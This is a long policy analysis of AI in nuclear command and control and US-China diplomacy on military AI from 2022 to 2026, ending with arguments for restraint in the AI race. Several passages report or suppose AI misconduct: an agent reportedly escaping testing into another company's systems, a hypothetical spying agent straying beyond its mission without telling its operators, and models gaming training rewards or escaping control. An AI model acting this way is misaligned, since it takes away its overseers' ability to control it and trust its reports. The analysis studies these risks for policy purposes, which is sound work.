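Nuclear command and control involves much work before anyone decides to launch. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists the tasks as monitoring the situation, planning, managing forces and carrying out orders. In this field, AI means software that has learned from large amounts of data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Such software could search satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch, help analysts judge what an enemy is doing, help planners match weapons to targets, or transmit and carry out a launch order.

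No country has been attacked with nuclear missiles, so engineers have few real examples with which to train or test a warning system. RSIS points out that software that does well in simulations may still raise false alarms in use. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the software missed a particular threat, and the problem might not be discovered until a crisis. Fast software leaves leaders less time to think or to contact the other side. Officers under pressure may also trust the software's advice because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

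A person could make the decision and still get it badly wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, only about 1% of alarms are real. An officer who has heard that the system is 99% accurate may believe the alarm is almost certainly real, and say so to a president who has a few minutes to respond.

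As with nuclear locks, each country is safer if the other's warning system works well, and AI might make these systems more reliable. If better software cut false alarms in the example to one day in 100,000, the share of real alarms would rise to about 9%. A government can therefore want to use AI in its warning system but keep it out of the launch decision.

### The pledge of 2022

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. They did so without asking Russia or China for anything in return. The United States then tried to get other countries to make the same promise.

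In February 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, a senior State Department official, presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of practices for armed forces. The original version included the nuclear pledge. By November, 45 other countries had joined the United States in endorsing the declaration, which no longer included the pledge. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) quotes Jenkins explaining that the government had removed it so that it would not become "a stumbling block". She did not name the countries that had objected. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* concludes that China cannot have been the only country with doubts.

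### Woodside, Geneva and Seoul

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. A Hong Kong newspaper had reported that they would pledge to ban AI from drones and from the control of nuclear warheads. They agreed only to have experts from the two countries discuss the risks of AI. According to Lawfare, they set up no formal talks on nuclear command. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was to keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official.

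The Americans also applied pressure in public. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that on 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States would welcome a matching pledge from China and Russia. Twelve days later, mid-level American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) says that neither side expected concrete results. In its account of the meeting, China complained sternly about American restrictions on AI technology, which included export controls on advanced chips.

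In September 2024 South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series it had started with the Netherlands. About 60 of the roughly 100 countries present endorsed a "blueprint for action" that repeated the language of the 2022 pledge. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) notes that China did not endorse it, and that the organisers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

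### Why China held back

Before the Lima meeting, Chinese officials avoided saying directly that humans must control nuclear launches, though China had not argued that machines should control nuclear weapons. In December 2021, it submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations weapons conference in Geneva. The paper called for weapons to remain under human control, asked major powers to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, and warned them against using it to seek absolute military advantage.

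One reason may have been China's policy of no first use. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has said it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it has urged other nuclear powers to make the same pledge, which the United States has not done. To Beijing, an American proposal about who makes the decision could look like a way to avoid the more important question of whether to strike first. The policy also made the American proposal easy to accept, because a country that intends to wait until it has been attacked has less need for a machine that decides in seconds.

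China's distrust of American motives also mattered. Lawfare suggests that "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it, may have played a part. The United States had also bound itself publicly beforehand, so it had no concession left to trade. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that China was trying to counter American efforts to set the rules for military AI, and that it often objected to the word "responsible" as political and vague. But China had endorsed the first REAIM summit's "call to action" on responsible military AI in 2023, so the word alone cannot have been the obstacle. Chinese officials had similar suspicions about American proposals for safety at sea.

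China was also reluctant to discuss its arsenal. RSIS cites an estimate that China had about 500 warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021, while the United States had 3,708. A conversation about who controls a launch soon leads to questions about how warning reaches leaders and how ready the missiles are. Answers would help an enemy plan an attack on the command system, and a smaller force has more to lose from such an attack. China might also gain some leverage if its enemies feared that it would retaliate automatically after a strike had killed its leaders.

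Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, adds a diplomatic reason. Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so an agreement between China and the United States would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Sullivan also rejects the view of some American analysts that the subject was an easy one to agree on, arguing that nothing is easy to agree on with the Chinese government, especially on security.

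The inequality from the start of this account helps explain why such an easy promise took so long. When neither side expects the danger to arise, small diplomatic drawbacks can decide the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing saw a 1% chance that Washington would hand launch decisions to AI, and thought this would raise the risk of an inadvertent war by 0.1 percentage points. If such a war would do China 10,000 units of harm, a promise that eliminated that chance would be worth 0.01 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 0.1 units. If irritating Moscow did China just 1 unit of harm, that would be ten times what the promise was worth.

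### What Biden and Xi agreed

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner", language that closely follows China's 2021 paper. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point about nuclear weapons, which China had never said before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

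In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan told reporters he was not saying that anyone had been about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He said the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area. He called the statement nuclear risk reduction and reserved "arms control" for the number of weapons and where states deploy them. His use of "arms control" is narrower than Schelling's, but it let him separate the statement from any discussion of China's growing arsenal.

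The Lima statement was much narrower than the pledge China had been asked to match. Read literally, the two texts cover the following:

| Step | 2022 pledge | Lima statement |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | Covered if critical to the decision | Not mentioned |
| Analysis and advice | Covered if critical to the decision | Not mentioned |
| War planning | Covered if critical to the decision | Not mentioned |
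| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Carrying out the order | Covered if critical | Not mentioned |

The narrower wording may be why China agreed in Lima two months after declining to endorse the Seoul text. But the negotiations had been going on for a year, so the Lima wording may already have existed in September. China may also have disliked other parts of the Seoul document. The setting in Lima was also better for Beijing, because its president made the statement jointly with the American president and the text included language from China's own paper, whereas in Seoul China would have been one of about 60 countries endorsing a formula that the United States, Britain and France had written.

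Biden also had only two months left in office, and both governments wanted a calm transition. A small agreement let Xi show this while giving up little. When a reporter asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one. The Americans had to find wording and an occasion that made agreement less awkward. They probably did not have to persuade China of the danger, since it had never disputed that people should control powerful weapons.

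### What the promise is worth

The statement is unlikely to have lowered the risk of war by much, because neither side was about to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Compliance is also impossible to verify. Sullivan writes that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles and warheads, and that working out everything an algorithm can do is harder still. Even if China showed visitors its launch software, its engineers could replace it the next day.

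The lack of inspection matters less here than it did for biological weapons, because a leader who secretly gave a machine the power to launch would mostly be giving up his own power. The most likely exception is a leader who fears that a surprise attack would kill him before he could order retaliation. He might want an automatic response, but it would deter an attack only if his enemies knew about or suspected it, and telling them would mean openly breaking the promise.

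The omission of warning and advice is more serious, because the president who acts on a false alarm in the earlier example has full control of the decision. The two governments also have not defined "human control." Breaking Defense reports that China counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. If Chinese officials think of nuclear command the same way, a heavily automated system could satisfy the statement as long as somebody could stop it. The 2022 pledge has a similar weakness, because "involvement" could mean no more than an officer approving what appears on a screen.

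Both countries also have stronger reasons to compete over these earlier steps. An armed force that detects an attack sooner or plans faster may gain an advantage, and it will worry that its rival is doing the same. Another report in Dawn described governments as facing a "prisoner's dilemma" over limits on military AI. Letting a machine make the launch decision offers little such advantage, whatever the rival does. China's agreement to keep that decision under human control is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on AI in warning or planning.

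Sullivan answers that "you need to start somewhere" and build from basic principles. In his 2026 article, he argues that the statement was significant because it showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing hard. He negotiated it, so he has a reason to stress how difficult and important it was. But his claim is modest and has some precedent. The 1963 hotline also required little of either side, and the test ban followed within weeks, though it had causes of its own.

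Little followed the statement at first. Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance that Donald Trump, who would take office in January 2025, would carry the agreement forward. Camp and Bachman (2025) found in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* that, as of April 2025, the new administration had not said whether it would continue talks on AI. The two governments took up AI again in 2026, but under a different American president and with a wider agenda, so it is hard to say how much the Lima statement contributed. The statement has so far been most clearly useful at the United Nations, where other countries could quote China's own words.

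### Russia and the vote at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) took note of the Lima statement and the British and French pledge, and urged other states to make similar declarations. It also went well beyond the Lima statement by demanding human control and oversight of the whole command system and urging nuclear powers to publish policies saying that AI would not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own.

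The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

In the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called the proposal "clearly premature" because states had not agreed on what AI or human control meant. He said that AI in nuclear systems was inseparable from strategic stability as a whole, and that nuclear-armed countries should be the main ones to discuss it.

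The point about definitions has some force against a resolution that covers an entire command system, but less against the Lima statement, because a government can promise that a person will make the final decision without defining AI. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear powers would be more convincing if such talks were under way. *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025), from the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, notes that a long-running dialogue on nuclear risk, sponsored by the five recognised nuclear powers, does not cover AI. The resolution could cite pledges from all of those five except Russia.

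The three Western governments stood by their own pledge even though they voted against the resolution. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, they repeated the 2022 wording and said they opposed the resolution because it gave too little weight to the benefits of AI. The American commitment had therefore survived the change of president. According to RSIS, China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers. A government can commit itself to human control and still not want the General Assembly to supervise that commitment.

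Some countries without nuclear weapons also had doubts. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the text did not address the particular features of human control of nuclear weapons or explain how the follow-up work would proceed. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for the session that began in September 2026.

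### The declaration and the summits since Lima

Camp and Bachman counted 55 endorsements of the Political Declaration in April 2025, about ten more than in November 2023. The declaration still lacked the nuclear clause. The United States meanwhile became warier of international rules on military AI. It voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024, but a year later it was one of five countries to vote against a similar resolution, which 167 supported. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

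The REAIM summits have lost support too. The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 text, but China did not join the United States in endorsing the Seoul text. Neither endorsed the outcome of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 states that attended, 40 had endorsed it by late February, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, including Britain, France and Pakistan. Several attendees told reporters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate.

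The A Coruña text does not mention human control of nuclear weapons. An expert commission linked to the summits had recommended a legally binding agreement on such control in September 2025. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) calls the recommendation's omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. The meeting ended without an announcement of a fourth summit.

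## The 2026 talks between Trump and Xi on AI

While the international summits on military AI were losing support, the American and Chinese governments discussed the subject directly with each other. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned a fourth meeting in Miami in December. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. An American official said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. Unlike the Lima statement on nuclear launches, the channel gives each government a way to tell the other when its own AI has gone wrong, though neither has to use it.

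### AI joins the trade talks

At the Beijing summit, the presidents agreed to set up a Board of Trade to choose goods for tariff cuts. The same economic officials also handled AI. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Lonergan, the United States proposed a dialogue there in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers.

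China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said that the September trade talks had included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' system of economic consultations. Trade talks were an unusual place to discuss a security problem. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) notes that in Beijing the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles, while in Washington several agencies share the work. Economic officials were already meeting often, which made the AI dialogue easier to start. But a breakdown over tariffs could also disrupt the AI talks, and the current tariff truce expires in January 2027.

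On 24 September, the day Trump received Xi at the White House, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Two years earlier, Washington had pressed a hesitant Beijing to endorse this principle for nuclear weapons, and Xi was now urging it himself, though in much more general terms.

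### Three descriptions of the Washington agreement

The two governments first described the result of the presidents' meeting differently. China said, in an account quoted by Lonergan, that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that "AI must be kept under human control". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) was more definite, announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and the later Chinese wording, which match almost phrase for phrase.

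| | China, after the meeting | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two sides "can continue" it | A new SI Dialogue on risks and benefits | A new AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | No date | By November | In November |
| Incidents | Jointly prevent misuse and abuse | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not only for machines more capable than people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. China's statement kept the old term. The difference is harmless in itself, but it is a reason to be cautious when an American official says Xi has accepted something and China has not confirmed it.

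The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That may matter as much as the AI channel, because military officers as well as the Treasury would have to respond to an incident involving armed forces. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the presidents met. The presidents may therefore have approved what Bessent and He had already prepared, which is normal for a summit.

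### The dialogue and the channel after September

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Comparing test methods resembles the exchanges that RAND recommended, although some tests can also help a developer make a model more capable.

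It is not publicly clear whether the November exchange took place. It was still due on 17 November, two days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. They talked about AI there, but that conversation cannot replace a meeting between specialists. The state of the channel is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

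The governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into a system belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. An American official might see this as the company's problem, while a Chinese official might want to know whether the same agent could reach Chinese networks. If the threshold is high, the channel may go unused until a crisis, when nobody has practised using it. If it is low, each side will regularly tell the other where its models fail. In either case, the government must first learn of the incident, and a company may have reasons to delay reporting it.

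According to the same article, China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed items. This is a surprising weakness for a government that complains about American rule-making. The lack of a clear public agenda also makes it hard for outsiders to tell which dangers Beijing most wants to discuss.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

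Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
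- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different rules. The first, taken literally, would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles because the crew would react too slowly. Neither navy is likely to have agreed in a conversation to give up such guns. The third covers only the start of a major operation. If AI software proposes 500 targets and a general has ten minutes to approve the list, he has 1.2 seconds for each target, but the operation still complies because a human was involved.

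The official Chinese account contains none of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He does not mention military operations. That phrase could refer equally to weapons or to a commercial model that its owner can no longer control. Lonergan adds that Chinese leaders see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, so the phrase may cover that concern too.

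The understanding has no known written text. Trump's account of it was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that the leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders' approaches as contrasting. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

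Bessent had travelled with Trump, so he was well placed to know what happened, but he was also presenting the trip's achievements and had a reason to make the outcome sound firm. His report is still plausible. China's 2021 position paper called for weapons to remain under human control, and its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated this at a UN meeting in June 2026. Xi could have said something similar to Trump without changing Chinese policy. It remains doubtful whether he meant it as an agreement, and whether Chinese commanders have received any instruction because of it.

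In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Planners of such strikes would need to know whether a "major military operation" means a war, a day's bombing or a single attack, and how much a person must examine before approving one.

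### The statement with Putin

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin, and the three announced a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) calls the three-way meeting unprecedented. The presidents declared that they were committed to strategic stability and that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed that sentence in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

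The joint statement set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks, and the Arms Control Association does not report any mention of AI in it. The announcement still matters somewhat because the three countries had little else in place. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Washington had broken off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. American and Chinese officials last held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2026 they met only quietly, on the sidelines of other meetings, to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

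Xi may also have softened the Chinese position. China has traditionally refused to discuss arms control with the United States and Russia until they make deep cuts, because their arsenals are much larger. Xi did not repeat this condition in his public speech in Shenzhen. But Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his. If his account is accurate, China still sets this condition in private.

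A dialogue on nuclear risk would be a natural place to discuss AI in warning systems, the part of nuclear command that the Lima statement left out. It would also bring in Russia, which has given no pledge on human control. But Moscow could slow down an arrangement that Washington and Beijing might reach by themselves, and China might hesitate to accept terms in front of Russia that it would otherwise accept.

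### Proposals from unofficial talks

American and Chinese experts had been doing some of the preparatory work since 2019 in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University. They had held eleven rounds by January 2025, meeting in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video (Brookings, 2025). The participants found early on that they had no common definitions and could not be sure what the other side's answers meant, so they wrote a shared glossary of AI terms.

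The United States and China now need a shared glossary because they have no agreed meanings for "human control", "incident" or "major military operation". Writing one is slow and produces no immediate result. Experts can also explore ideas that their governments are not ready to propose, as scientists at the Pugwash conferences did with limits on missile defence.

In September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, two participants published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). According to AsiaOne's summary of the proposals, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants each country to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems.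 He also proposes protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

### An intrusion with minutes to judge it

The experts worried, for example, that an American AI agent spying on a Chinese defence supplier could follow a connection its operators did not know about and begin copying files from a computer that carries missile warnings to Beijing. Chinese technicians would see unfamiliar software in a network that China would need if it came under attack. An enemy planning a surprise attack might well begin by disabling that network, and the officers on duty would have perhaps ten minutes to decide what to tell their leaders.

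Washington could settle some of their questions by sending a notice that identifies the software as American, states when it entered, lists the machines it reached and explains how to remove it. Beijing could then stop wondering whether a third country was responsible, and would know which of its computers to distrust.

The Chinese officers could not tell from the notice what the Americans intended, because a government that was really attacking would also say it was an accident. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the officers initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%. The table shows the chance of each response from Washington and how suspicious the officers should be after receiving it.

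| What Washington sends within ten minutes | If it was an accident | If it is an attack | Chance of an attack after this response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 50% | 24% |
| An assurance that nobody authorised it | 40% | 48% | 23% |
| Working instructions for removing the software | 20% | 2% | 2% |

On these figures, the assurance is hardly better than silence, because an attacker would be about as likely to send it as an honest government. The instructions help because an attacker would not want China to remove the software. The officers still need time to test the instructions, and cannot be sure the Americans have not left something else behind.

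The helpful message would show China how the agent got in and how American cyber tools work, which is the disclosure cost, D, in the inequality. The honest explanation would also be awkward, because Washington would have to say that the agent had strayed from a different spying mission, and few governments admit to espionage. An official with ten minutes to decide might prefer the bare assurance because it reveals nothing, even though it achieves little.

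Washington may not know about the intrusion, because an agent that has exceeded its instructions may not have reported this to its operators. Beijing would then have to use the channel first, to ask whether the software is American and demand that it stop. If the copying ended two minutes later, the officers would learn more from that than from any assurance.

Jiang suggests that a government could also say it was still investigating. This is often the only honest answer in the first few minutes. In the example, it would probably reassure the officers no more than the other assurance did, but it would give them a reason to wait for a second message. Waiting is easier for a country whose forces can survive an attack, and China's no-first-use policy also allows it.

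Getting any answer may be harder if the intrusion goes the other way. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She writes that Chinese officials will not communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Technology has removed most of the delay that held up Khrushchev's letter in 1962, but China's leaders must still approve a reply. The governments could agree in advance on the wording of a first notice and let a duty officer send it, though China would have to trust junior officers with a conversation that its system reserves for leaders.

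The proposed red lines would make such intrusions rarer, but they would not make the remaining ones easier to interpret. Suppose there would otherwise be eight accidental intrusions and two deliberate ones over some period, and a rule against autonomous attacks prevents six of the accidents. Of the four intrusions that remain, half are deliberate, compared with a fifth before. Each one would then look more suspicious, which makes a working channel more valuable.

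The victim of an attack also cannot see whether a person ordered it. The proposals, as AsiaOne describes them, restrict what AI may do by itself but leave a human commander free to order the same operation. A ban on all attacks on nuclear command systems would be simpler, and simple prohibitions have tended to last better in war. But it would demand more of both countries, because each might want to disable the other's command system if war came, and neither could check that the other had stopped preparing to do so.

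### Confidence-building without limits

Lonergan argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. Her definition of "arms control" is narrower than Schelling's, but her practical point is right under either one, because the presidents agreed to talk about their AI systems but accepted no limits on what those systems can do.

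Like the 1963 hotline, the channel leaves each government free to decide what to send, so neither gives up much, which helps explain how quickly they agreed. If Beijing gains leverage from American uncertainty about China's AI, it can keep that leverage by staying silent. China's agreement to the channel is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a rule it could be caught breaking.

Both governments had reasons to want at least this much. China warned in 2021 that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Lonergan thinks each country sees a trade-off between that danger and AI's military advantages, which include better intelligence, faster targeting and improved command. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing "the commanding heights" of science and technology.

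Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the maritime consultations the two militaries began in 1998. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The maritime talks have survived for more than a quarter of a century, but China cancelled them in 2022 to punish Washington, and for years the two sides had no agreed rules for judging incidents. An AI dialogue that copied them would need both a reason for China to keep attending and some idea of proper conduct.

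Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful about measures that concern both AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would go out of date more slowly than AI changes. Much of the technology also comes from private companies whose standards and testing practices are partly public, and negotiators could refer to these without revealing secret programmes. This is a good argument for agreeing on how to test a warning system, but it helps less with the intrusion described above, because the most sensitive facts in that case concern a secret operation.

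### The claim that safety stands apart from competition

When CNBC asked about the understanding on military operations, Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". He is largely right about the narrowest version of the rule because, as with the Lima promise, leaders have little to gain from letting a machine start a war, however hard their countries compete.

Competition matters more for smaller and faster decisions. A navy whose drones must wait for a person's approval may lose to one that lets its drones act alone, so each has a reason to interpret "major" in its own favour. Competition also affects incident reporting. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. An official who believes this will be slow to tell China where an American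 model failed.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including through overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, that Chinese orders for it were few, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. Beijing regards such controls as part of the discussion of AI safety, and argues that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

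A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina favours exchanges on incident reporting and model testing, and would include red lines in nuclear command. But she insists on reciprocity, and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessment systems that the United States designed alone. An American proposal to compare test methods could look like an attempt to do that, especially in a week when Washington was tightening its controls.

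The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new restrictions, and the official Chinese account of it does not mention chips. This supports Bessent's claim only weakly, because Xi was hosting leaders from across the region and had little to gain from a public quarrel. Working meetings are much easier to call off, so a better test is whether specialists keep meeting after the next round of controls.

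That is less certain because the two governments mean different things by strategic stability. The American meaning concerns first strikes and arms races, and has little to do with chip controls. In Xinhua's account, Xi speaks of "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and the two sides agree to draw up an action plan for it. Xi discussed trade, drugs, fraud, AI and Taiwan in the same conversation. Under this broader meaning, new chip controls or an arms sale to Taiwan can damage strategic stability, and China could suspend the AI talks in response without seeing the issues as separate.

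## Arguments for restraint in the race for advanced AI

The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 leaves both countries free to build the most capable AI they can. Some researchers want much more restraint, and say neither government should race for a decisive military lead because the race endangers the winner too. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) calls avoiding the race a shared American and Chinese interest. "The Manhattan Trap", by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses game theory to reach a similar conclusion (summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*).

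These writers use "superintelligence" more narrowly than the White House does, to mean AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most of them. The prize in the race would be a decisive strategic advantage, though nobody knows whether AI could provide one. Such an advantage is a lead so great that its holder could get its way in any contest indefinitely.

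### Three dangers to the winner

A government might win the race and then find that it cannot control what it has built. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, explains how in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers. Developers train models on more data than anyone could check, then train them further by trial and error, rewarding them for solving problems. A model may learn to produce whatever people will accept as a solution, and coding models sometimes did this already in 2025. The danger grows if AI systems take over AI research, because each generation would then design the next with few people watching.

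An AI system that escaped control in the United States could do as much harm in China, and vice versa. Loss of control is therefore the clearest example of a harm that both sides would share. A country cannot avoid it by winning the race, nor by stopping alone, since its rival's system might do the same damage.

A rival that expects to fall hopelessly behind may also attack before the leader builds AGI. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. The attacker could use anything from missiles to quiet sabotage. But Mueller also gives reasons why China might not attack. It could let the Americans build AGI first, then steal what they learn and put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI developed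 by a private American company.

The third danger is that armed forces will field AI before it works properly. Brundage points out that companies typically gave outside testers days or weeks with a new model in 2025, but two years earlier had sometimes held models back for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expects similar pressure on armed forces, and fears a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other faster than anyone can intervene.

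Mueller, by contrast, assumes that wars do not start by accident, and says the historical evidence for this is strong. But that evidence comes from crises in which leaders had hours or days to change their minds, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962, so it is less reassuring about systems that act in seconds.

Haste is the easiest of these dangers to explain to a general, because the general's own troops would suffer if the software failed. A government can also test its weapons properly without waiting for an agreement. But competition discourages testing, and better safety can encourage riskier use, as American officials feared would happen if Pakistan got locks for its nuclear weapons. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which better safety can also encourage more risk-taking, and competition is especially dangerous when the rivals are closely matched.

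Some analysts think going slowly is the greater danger. Sarah Kreps argues that states are most likely to misjudge each other during a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so she would shorten that period by developing AI quickly and openly. Her argument depends on openness, which a race for military advantage makes less likely.

### When restraint is the better bet

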